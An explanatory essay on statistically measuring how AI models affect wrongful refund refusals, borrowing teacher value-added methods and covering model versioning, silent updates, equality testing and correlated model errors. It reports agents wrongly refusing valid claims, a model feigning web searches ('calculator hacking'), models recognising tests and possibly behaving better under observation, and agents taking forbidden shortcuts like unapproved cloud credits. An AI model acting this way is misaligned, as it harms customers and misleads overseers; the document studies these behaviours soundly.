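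Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, objected that last year's scores can't serve as a placebo test, because researchers use those scores to estimate value-added. Suppose a teacher moves from fourth to fifth grade in the same school. If last year's fourth graders happened to do unusually well, their luck raises both the teacher's estimate and the earlier scores of this year's fifth graders. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff simulated data in which their design was valid by construction, and Rothstein's test still rejected it. In the New York data, excluding teachers who had taught the same students the year before reduced the slope on earlier scores from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052, and the main result barely changed.

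That explains most of the problem in New York but perhaps not all of it in North Carolina. There, the forecasts were also related to students' family income and ethnicity, which luck on a test can't change. Chetty and colleagues found no such link with parents' income in New York.

The two sides also disagreed about teachers who had no estimate, often because they had taught in the district for only a year or two. Leaving out their classes may distort the sample, while treating them as average adds errors that push the slope down. Rothstein treated them as average in one version and got a slope of 0.904. Chetty and colleagues reply that there is no sign of forecast bias in schools with complete data. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates* repeated the test in Los Angeles and found that the handling of missing estimates did not affect the results.

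Rothstein's preferred slope is about 0.85. With that slope, the forecast of 1.8 extra wrong refusals in the refund example would overstate the true average, which would be about 1.5. With the original New York slope, the average would be 1.75. The difference would hardly matter to a retailer deciding whether to adopt Model B, but a regulator who wants to name and punish a particular model would need more than a forecast that is accurate on average.

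### Correct on average and wrong about each model

Biases in the estimates of individual models can cancel out in the forecast test. If $\mu$ is a model's true effect and $b$ is the lasting bias in its estimate, the slope is:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{Cov}(\mu,b)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\mu,b)}$$

For example, suppose the true effects have a variance of 4, the biases have a variance of 1, and their covariance is −1. The slope is then 3 ÷ 3 = 1, even though the standard deviation of the biases is half that of the true effects. This could happen if firms gave their easiest claims to the worst models, which would make those models look better than they are.

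Chetty and colleagues consider an exact cancellation unlikely, but Rothstein answers that partial cancellation is plausible. If biases are unrelated to teachers' true effects, a slope of about 0.85 implies that the biases have 10% to 20% of the variance of the true effects. If the correlation between them is −0.3, a value Rothstein takes from another study, the share is nearly 35%. Both sides agree that the test can't measure biases for individual teachers.

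Interactions can go undetected in the same way. In the table below, half of the retailers that switch have a refund target, and the target triples the difference between models. The forecasts are based on earlier firms, half of which also had a refund target.

| Switch | Retailer has a target? | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | No | 6 | 3 |
| A to B | Yes | 6 | 9 |
| A to C | No | 2 | 1 |
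| A to C | Yes | 2 | 3 |

The slope across the four retailers is exactly 1, but every forecast is wrong. The slope is 0.5 for retailers without targets and 1.5 for those with them, so testing each group separately reveals the problem. To do this, the analyst has to know which firms have targets, or at least suspect that targets matter.

The average will also be wrong if future adopters differ from past ones. If the next retailers to adopt Model B all have targets, refusals will rise by 9, not the predicted 6. Chetty and colleagues similarly warn that their result applies only to the kinds of staff changes that occurred. If honors math teachers never taught regular classes, the data couldn't show how well they would do there. Estimates from fast-growing online shops may be just as uninformative about an insurance company.

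### Making a forecast for an AI model

Suppose East plans to replace Model C with Model B. The analyst estimates both models' effects without using any of East's records, and B's effect is 2 wrong refusals per 100 higher than C's. Multiplying this difference by a reliability of 0.6 gives a forecast rise of 1.2, from East's current rate of 6 to 7.2. After the switch, East's rate is 7.7, a rise of 1.7. Over the same period, the rate at similar retailers that kept their models rises by 0.5. Subtracting this from East's rise leaves 1.2, which matches the forecast.

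One accurate forecast proves little, because East's rate might have moved that much by chance. Suppose changes in a retailer's rate from ordinary drift have a standard deviation of 4, and the forecasts for different switches have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 independent switches, the standard error of the slope is 4 ÷ √400, or 0.2, so the analyst could tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5 but not from 0.8.

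The dispute about teachers suggests that if East buys its agent from a supplier, the analyst should also leave out the supplier's other customers. Otherwise, a change that the supplier makes for everyone could affect both the forecast and the result, as a lucky class did in New York. The analyst should also test the forecasts on switches that firms didn't choose, such as those forced by a government's withdrawal of a model, to avoid merely predicting that firms will keep making the same choices.

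### Giving each manager several teams

The experiment described earlier, which assigned each manager to several teams at random, avoids many of these difficulties. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the study, explains why one team per manager isn't enough. If a team does better than its members' skills predict, the manager may be good, or those three people may just work well together.

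The experiment had 555 participants, and each manager led four different teams, each made up of the manager and two other people. The teams solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems. A team's score was the lowest of its three results, so the manager had to notice which kind of problem the team was doing worst on. With the members' individual skills held equal, a manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations.

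Weidmann and colleagues then checked whether the laboratory results predicted career outcomes. Among 73 participants with usable LinkedIn profiles, managers who had scored one standard deviation higher had received 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with an average of 0.25. This is encouraging, but a promotion shows that a manager pleased an employer, not necessarily that they managed well.

A supplier of refund agents could run a similar experiment by randomly assigning models to its client retailers. The analyst would estimate each model's effect from half the retailers and use the estimates to predict behavior at the other half. The sample would need to include retailers with and without refund targets. In Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, all managers worked under the same payment scheme, so the results can't show whether a good manager stays good when the incentives change.

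### Predicting behavior before release

AI developers have a related problem when they use tests before release to predict how a model will behave with real users. The best published check of such predictions is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method called deployment simulation. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. The forecast is the share of these replies that an AI grader marks as misbehavior. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

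For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior and fixed the forecasts before they looked at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also tested the method on earlier releases. For the kinds of misbehavior whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of these kinds. On those, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the simulation was right 92% of the time.

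Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even a forecast of no change would do well on this measure, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and no more accurate overall. It did better where behavior really changed, with the more accurate prediction in 8 of 11 cases. A forecast for a retailer should likewise have to be more accurate than the assumption that its refusals will stay the same.

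The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Most of the error remained, so the new users' requests were not the main cause. The simulated software also differed from the real software. With a perfect copy, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

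Realistic conversations probably also help because models can often recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a laboratory estimate will be too favorable.

This study followed one company's models in one product and excluded business customers, so it doesn't show that a model's conduct carries over from firm to firm. But a retailer such as East could use the same method before switching to Model B, by running last month's claims through B with East's own instructions and refund target, without sending the replies to customers. This replay would capture any reaction B has specifically to East's target, which a forecast from other firms' averages would miss. It would not show how customers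 respond to B's replies, or how East's engineers would change the instructions once they saw B's score.

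## What counts as the same model

A forecast for Model B is useful only if the next firm that buys "Model B" gets the same thing as earlier buyers. Economists who study executives don't have this problem, because a manager is the same person in every job. "Model B" could refer to a set of weights, a product or a line of products, and the developer can change what it sells under that name without telling anyone.

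### Six possible definitions

A language model's core is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Customers usually get them as part of a larger system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the weights from changes to the rest of that system, such as the provider's own instructions, its safety filters and its rules for choosing which model handles a request. It also distinguishes a family name, such as "GPT-5", from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one fixed version.

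| What counts as one model | Example | What the model effect then measures |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together | The results of training, averaged over different safeguards |
| A dated version | One snapshot of GPT-5 | One release, as its developer serves it |
| A product name | "deepseek-chat" | Whatever has answered under that name |
| A family | All Claude Opus models | What a developer's successive releases have in common |
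| A fine-tuned copy | A model that a supplier trained further on refund cases | The original training plus the supplier's |
| Weights plus scaffold | Claude Code running Opus 4.8 | The whole agent |

The right definition of "the same model" depends on who is asking. A developer who wants to know whether its training caused the mistaken refusals needs to measure the effect of the weights alone, while a retailer choosing an agent cares about the whole product, including any filter that interferes with the agent's work.

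Public information limits which definition of "the same model" a researcher can use. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a firm's software send requests to a model. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name then referred to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times, so a retailer that wrote that name into its software in 2024 has switched models without changing its code.

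### The launch of Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic said at launch that it would tell users whenever this happened, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

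The original system card also described a limit that users would not see. Willison (2026) copied the passage on June 10, the day after the launch. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting its internal activity or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

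Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy that same day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying "we made the wrong tradeoff". The system card's changelog for June 11 records that these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model, though Anthropic kept some description of the earlier version in the card's chapter on the model's welfare. Anthropic's developer account said only that the change would arrive "starting this week", according to a post quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so an analyst knows when Anthropic changed the document but not exactly when the model's behavior changed.

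The hidden limit probably affected no refund claims, but the visible fallback could. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and, according to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research, stays for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can turn on the fallback. Suppose two retailers both nominally use Fable 5, and each receives a refund request for a leaking bottle of pool chlorine that sets off the chemistry classifier. At the retailer that turned on the fallback, Opus 4.8 decides the claim. At the other, the request fails, and poorly written software might record the claim as refused.

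If the fallback model handles a share $p$ of a retailer's claims, and those claims are otherwise like the rest, the effect of the product is:

$$\mu_{\text{product}} = (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{Fable}} + p\,\mu_{\text{Opus}}$$

Suppose Opus makes 3 more wrong refusals per 100 claims than Fable. At a firm where 5% of claims fall back from Fable to Opus, the product's effect rises by only 0.15 wrong refusals per 100. At a chemical supplier where 40% of claims fall back, it rises by 1.2, so the same product appears to behave differently at different firms.

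An analyst helping a retailer decide what to buy is safer treating Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 4.8, as one product. The API's response shows when a fallback happened, so the analyst could instead label each claim with the model that answered it. But Opus 4.8's record would then contain only flagged claims, which may be harder than average. The same approach is safer for the later Claude Opus 5, which also falls back to Opus 4.8, though less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

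*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how Fable 5 returned in July, after its suspension, with a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests, and how some users complained of worse performance. The name was the same, and the weights may have been too, since the change Anthropic described was to the safeguards. It was nevertheless a different product for programmers, though probably not for a shoe retailer.

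### Unannounced changes and different hosts

Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit, though only in a 319-page document. Other changes become known only because outsiders look for them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

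These figures don't show how often a model's disposition changes. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and most hardware changes probably have little effect on refunds. But a change that leaves the weights alone can matter a lot. Chauvin and colleagues note that the social network X ran its chatbot Grok with altered instructions three times in 2025. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of these cases and a bad update for the third.

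Two companies can also serve the same published weights differently. To save money, a host may store the weights less precisely, which is called quantization. Some resellers substitute a cheaper model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. The survey also found a reseller offering the small model GLM-4-9B as GPT-5.

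### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

A model words its answers differently each time, so two different replies don't prove that two endpoints serve different models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by comparing many replies. The analyst sends the same prompts to both endpoints several times and measures how similar the replies are. If both serve the same model, replies from different endpoints should resemble each other as much as replies from the same endpoint do. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is:

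$$\text{MMD} = E[k(P,P')] + E[k(Q,Q')] - 2E[k(P,Q)]$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are two replies from the first endpoint to the same prompt, $Q$ and $Q'$ are two from the second, and $k$ is the similarity between two replies. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions at which two replies had the same text. If replies match at 40% of positions within each endpoint but at only 30% between endpoints, the statistic is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. To test whether chance could produce a value this large, the analyst shuffles the replies between the endpoints many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

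In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization and similar changes. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Newer tests are cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or piece of a word) and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint hourly for a year this way costs $0.14, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter reported probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents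 a test that doesn't need those probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

A dishonest provider can also mix the two models, sending only some requests to the cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers this possibility, and two papers from October 2026 develop tests for it. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) is based on the fact that an honest change of settings shifts all the replies a little, while partial substitution leaves a few replies that look very unusual for the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests sent to the substitute.

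False alarms are a bigger problem for a study of firms, because every retailer writes its own instructions. Wang and colleagues added instructions of three lengths to five small models without changing the weights. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. In some cases a single blank space was enough to cause a false alarm. Their own test measures actions instead of wording, by offering the agent several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and counting how often it picks each one. This test gave one false alarm in 15 and still told apart all 630 pairs of different models. However, it missed the substitution when the provider used the real model for half of the requests.

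Even a perfect equality test would be too strict for the manager design, because two endpoints can phrase their letters differently and still refuse the same claims. Gao and colleagues point out that the analyst can choose which feature of the replies to compare. If that feature is whether the agent refuses a valid claim, the statistic for that claim becomes the squared difference between the two endpoints' refusal rates. Because refusals are rare, the analyst would need many more replies, but could then treat two endpoints as one model when their refusal rates are close enough.

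All these tests need a reference. The analyst can run the original model if its weights are open, but for a closed model someone must have saved replies before the change. If nobody did, it is no longer possible to test what the endpoint served then.

### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, and their test could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A fine-tuned copy is therefore a different model by a strict standard.

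How much further training changes a model depends on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between models' choices of tools. The three Hermes models were made by applying the same conversation training to different base models, and each stayed closer to its own base than to the other Hermes models. But a Qwen3 model with extra training in reasoning was about 14 times farther from the other Qwen3 models than they were from each other. These distances reflect choices such as which calendar to use, rather than misconduct, so they only hint at how much models would differ in handling refunds.

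The analyst also has to decide whether fine-tuning belongs to the model or the firm. If a supplier fine-tunes a model on refund cases and sells it to fifty retailers, the fine-tuned version can have its own model effect. But if South fine-tunes a private copy and rewards it for avoiding refunds, the training is one of South's incentives, and South would probably repeat it with the next model it bought. Treating South's copy as a new model would count that incentive as part of the model effect, and the two would be impossible to separate because no other firm uses the copy.

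### Where the scaffold belongs

The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. If South wrote its own prompts and order-lookup tools, they stay when it replaces the model, so they belong to the firm effect. If South bought a finished agent, the scaffold changes with the model, so it belongs to the product. A host's hidden instructions also belong to the product. If a retailer rewrites its own prompts on the day it switches models, the analyst should treat the rewrite as a second change, like a new refund target.

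Keeping the old prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic advises developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these instructions make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much.

Two experiments measured how much scaffolds affect scores. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repairs, twice each. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each factor accounts for. Zhang and colleagues don't report these shares, but their nine average scores are enough to calculate them.

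| | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Software repairs | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separated |

The results look contradictory because the researchers chose very different models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, then built scaffolds ranging from a bare one to one with self-checks and the ability to undo mistakes. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved them by only 2.5 to 5. The medical study used finished scaffolds and models of more varied strength, and its results depended on which models were included. On tasks that involved searching long patient histories, scores varied more between models than between scaffolds across all five models, but the reverse was true for the three models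 in the main comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Since each score comes from only 200 attempts and many of the gaps were 3 points or less, some of these reversals may be due to chance.

The interactions can be large for particular pairs of model and tool. On tasks on hospital websites, removing a tool for keeping a written plan cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 18% to about zero, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did just as well without it. A retailer that adds such a tool could conclude that the tool is essential or useless, depending on which model the retailer uses.

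Neither experiment measured misconduct, but one medical result matters for an audit of refunds. In 9 of 10 comparisons, scaffolds differed more in how often the agent answered than in how well it scored on questions it answered under every scaffold. If a retailer's agent runs out of time, the customer gets no refund even though the model didn't refuse one. An auditor should count these cases separately from refusals.

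### When the labels are wrong

Suppose that Model B makes 3 more wrong refusals per 100 than Model A, but some firms get the other model without knowing it. If a share $e_A$ of the firms listed under A really use B, and a share $e_B$ of those listed under B really use A, the measured difference is:

$$(1 - e_A - e_B)(\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

If 20% of the labels on each side are wrong, the difference shrinks from 3 to 1.8, assuming the errors are unrelated to how firms behave. But if harsh retailers buy from the cheapest resellers, the substitute model will look worse or better than it is, depending on its label.

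Pooling several versions under one name causes a different error. In the earlier example of three retailers, South used Model B in the first half of the year and North used it in the second half. The comparison between Models A and C relied on both retailers using the same version of Model B. That comparison would be biased if the developer had updated B on July 1 and the new version made 2 more wrong refusals per 100 than the old one.

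| Effect relative to Model A | One Model B | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Old Model B | 3 | 1 |
| New Model B | 3 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | −1 |

Pooling the versions makes Model C look worse than A when it is better, although nobody updated either A or C.

Treating the versions as two models avoids this error but breaks the chain between A and C. North connects A only to the new B, and South connects C only to the old B, so the data can't produce the correct figures in the last column. In a larger study, splitting every model into versions would leave many versions with only a few switches, and noise would exaggerate the differences between them.

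A fourth retailer that kept Model B all year could repair the chain. Its refusals would rise by 2 in July, while refusals at East, which uses Model C, would stay the same. An unannounced update is therefore useful once its date is known, because it changes the model at many firms on a day none of them chose.

### Nested effects

Often no such retailer exists. A compromise is to give each model several effects, one inside another:

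$$\mu_m = a_{\text{family}} + b_{\text{version}} + c_{\text{fine-tune}} + d_{\text{deployment}}$$

The family effect is what a developer's versions have in common. The version effect is how much one release differs from its family, and the fine-tuning effect is how much a fine-tuned copy differs from its release. The deployment effect covers the host, the safety filters and any scaffold the vendor supplies. Prompts and tools the retailer writes are part of the firm effect.

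The analyst then shrinks each estimate toward the level above it, much as education researchers shrink a teacher's estimate toward the average:

$$\text{version estimate} = \text{family} + r\,(\text{raw estimate} - \text{family})$$

As before, $r$ is the reliability. The signal variance is $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of true version effects within a family. Suppose $\sigma_b^2$ is 2, the family's effect is 4, and a few early adopters of a new version give a raw estimate of 7 with a noise variance of 6. Then $r$ is 0.25 and the version's estimate is 4.75, close to its family's effect. If many more firms adopt the version and the noise variance falls to 0.5, $r$ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 6.4. A smaller $\sigma_b^2$ lowers $r$, so the method pools versions more when their true effects differ less.

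Nested effects can also reconnect A and C, because both versions of B belong to one family, but the link is weak. If version effects are independent with a variance of 2, the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 2, and all of that uncertainty carries over to the comparison of A with C. In the example, C's true effect is only 1 below A's, so the data could not show which model is better.

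The analyst can estimate $\sigma_b^2$ from firms that upgraded within a family, the most common kind of switch. Newer versions may behave better or worse. Li and colleagues found that violation rates on ODCV-Bench rose in four model families and fell in five.

Separating the effects of fine-tuning from those of deployment also requires overlap between versions and hosts. If only one host serves a version, researchers can't separate the effect of the host's quantization from that of the version's training. A regulator could still find that the product wrongly refuses its customers' requests more often, but wouldn't know whether the developer or the host was responsible.

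## Drawing conclusions from a handful of related models

Once an analyst has decided what counts as one model, there may be very few models to compare. Suppose 10,000 retailers use five models, with 2,000 on each. That is plenty of evidence about whether Model B refuses more valid claims than Model A. It is much weaker evidence about whether a certain way of training makes models refuse more valid claims, because there are only five models to compare, and some may be closely related.

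### Two questions, two sources of uncertainty

Suppose developers rewarded Models B and D, but not A, C and E, for closing cases quickly during training. Models' rates of wrong refusals also differ for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5 per 100. Among retailers that use the same model, the standard deviation is 4 per 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume retailers picked their models at random.

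The average for one model has a standard error of 4 ÷ √2,000, or 0.09. The difference between A and B therefore has a standard error of 0.13, so even a gap of half a refusal per 100 would be clear.

For the training method, the variance of the difference between the two groups of models is:

$$\left(\sigma_u^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{F}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is 1.5, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is 4, and $F$ is the number of retailers per model. The standard error is 1.37, and it would still be 1.37 with a million retailers per model. Adding retailers makes the estimate of Model B's rate more precise, but it doesn't help us tell whether B refuses claims because of the rewards or because of something else peculiar to B. Only adding models reduces this uncertainty, unlike limited mobility bias, which shrinks as more firms switch.

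An analyst who treated the 10,000 retailers as independent would get a standard error of 0.087, about sixteen times too small. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the mistake, known as the Moulton factor. With $M$ retailers per model and a correlation of $\rho$ between retailers that share a model, the true variance exceeds the naive one by a factor of:

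$$1 + (M-1)\rho$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.123, so the factor is about 247. The 10,000 retailers therefore provide about as much evidence about the training method as 40 retailers that each had its own model.

These five models are the whole market, so a regulator who only wants to describe the market today doesn't need to treat them as a sample. But a rule about training methods would apply to models that don't exist yet. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, quote the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 argument that even a whole population can be treated as a sample of the decisions that might have been taken. Here, the same developers, using the same rewards, could have ended up with a different B and D.

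### Counting models that resemble each other

So far the models' peculiarities have been unrelated. If they are correlated, an average over $n$ models is worth fewer than $n$ independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight models with a pairwise correlation ($\rho$) of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective count cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

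Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula on nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent models, and adding more similar models could not have raised that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Copies of a single model count for even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents that ran on the same model counted as about 1.4.

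The formula applies to averages, and a comparison between two types of model can turn out better or worse. The table assumes four models of each type and sets the variance of each model's peculiarity to 1.

| Which models have a correlation of 0.5 | Variance of the difference between types |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Every pair | 0.25 |
| Only pairs of the same type | 1.25 |

If the four models of one type share a flaw that the other four lack, the comparison can't separate the flaw's effect from the effect of the training. This is likely if a single developer made all four models of that type. A flaw that all eight models share cancels out of the comparison.

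The average correlation is also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their average correlation implied. Keeping only one model per provider did not eliminate the excess. A customer wrongly refused by one shop's model can try another shop, unless every shop's model makes the same mistake.

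### Why models are related

Some models are related because one developer built both, or because two developers started from the same published weights. A developer can also pass on some of an older model's habits by training a new model on its answers (distillation). Nearly all developers also train on much the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that overlapping data and similar training on human feedback may be reasons. By the formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent models.

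*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Sharing a developer raised this figure by only 2.2 percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy. The figure rose by about 13.5 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, both larger effects than on Helm.

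Some relationships between models are not public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no stated link between them. Counting them as two independent models would be a serious mistake.

These correlations may partly reflect differences in question difficulty rather than similarity between the models. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each get 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.19. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, and judged that difficulty was not a significant part of the explanation.

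Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, are less sure. They reanalyzed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they estimated the difficulties from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models got wrong for a shared reason would count as hard. When they used only OpenAI's models, those models looked unrelated, and began to look alike only when they added other developers' models. For Helm, they could not tell whether question difficulty or similarity between the models explained the correlation. For the larger leaderboard, they concluded that some of the similarity is real, because the models fell into clusters that seemed to match their developers.

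Kohli could measure difficulty independently of the models because 100 people had labeled each item. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. So difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation, though some items may be hard for models and easy for people.

Picking models from different families helps less than one might hope. In the newest of these studies, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' internal activations and judge whether a claim was true. With one kind of classifier, the errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Even at 0.26, no number of models would count as more than four independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation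 of Small Language Models* (2026) detected no extra correlation within families. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers or families may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

There are exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks was only 0.12, while the average correlation among eight other models was 0.90. A single $\rho$ for all ten models would not describe either group accurately.

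All of these studies measure mistakes in answering questions. How often two models get the same trivia wrong may not show how similarly they treat customers. The figures are a reason to doubt that models are independent, but an analyst can't put them directly into the formula for wrong refusals.

### How small a p-value can get

A permutation test makes the shortage of models easy to see. The analyst relabels the models in every possible way, as if different ones had received the special training. The p-value is the share of these relabelings that produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one. Jarosiewicz and Ross reshuffled managers based on the same idea, but they had far more managers than there are models.

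There are only ten ways to pick two models out of five, and the real labels are one of them, so the p-value for Models B and D can't be below 0.10. If only one model out of five had the training, the p-value couldn't be below 0.20, even if that model refused every claim it was given. With two models out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs and the minimum p-value is 1/28, or 0.036. Alvarez and colleagues recommend at least 20 comparison units for a test with a single treated unit to reach the 5% level.

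A low p-value can also be misleading. Relabeling makes sense if any of the models could equally well have received the training, but developers don't choose training methods at random. The models' rates should also be about equally noisy. A model with 20 retailers has a much less stable average than one with 2,000, so it will come out as the most extreme more often than it should. Finally, the null hypothesis is that the training made no difference to any model. If the training made some models better and others worse by the same amount, the test could reject that hypothesis even though the average effect was zero.

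### Two Gemini models, or one Google?

*Instrumental Choices*, for example, tested ten models from seven labs on seven office-like tasks in which a shortcut was available but usually forbidden. In one task, an agent short of cloud credits could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did 168 runs. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models took it in 6.5% or less, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did.

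The two Gemini models together were 14.8 percentage points above the other eight. How certain that gap is depends on what the calculation treats as random. The first row below is a simple calculation from the published counts. The other two come from the paper's bootstrap, which repeatedly redrew the data with replacement and recalculated the gap.

| What varies | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
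|---|---|
| Each run separately | 10.7 to 18.9 |
| The seven tasks | 5.2 to 26.6 |
| The tasks and the models | 3.4 to 28.4 |

The last interval is probably still too narrow as a guide to Google's models in general. Resampling two models with nearly identical rates always gives an average of about 17%, so the bootstrap can't reflect how much a third Gemini model might differ.

Permutation tests on the same results give different p-values depending on what counts as one observation. If the unit is a pair of models, the Gemini pair has the largest gap of 45 possible pairs, so the p-value is 1/45, or 0.02. If the unit is the lab, Google is one of seven, so the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. Both p-values overstate the evidence if the analyst chose Google after seeing that it came out highest. Another test avoids this problem by calculating how often the top two models would come from the same lab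 if the ranking were random. Three labs had two models each, so the p-value is 3/45, or 0.07.

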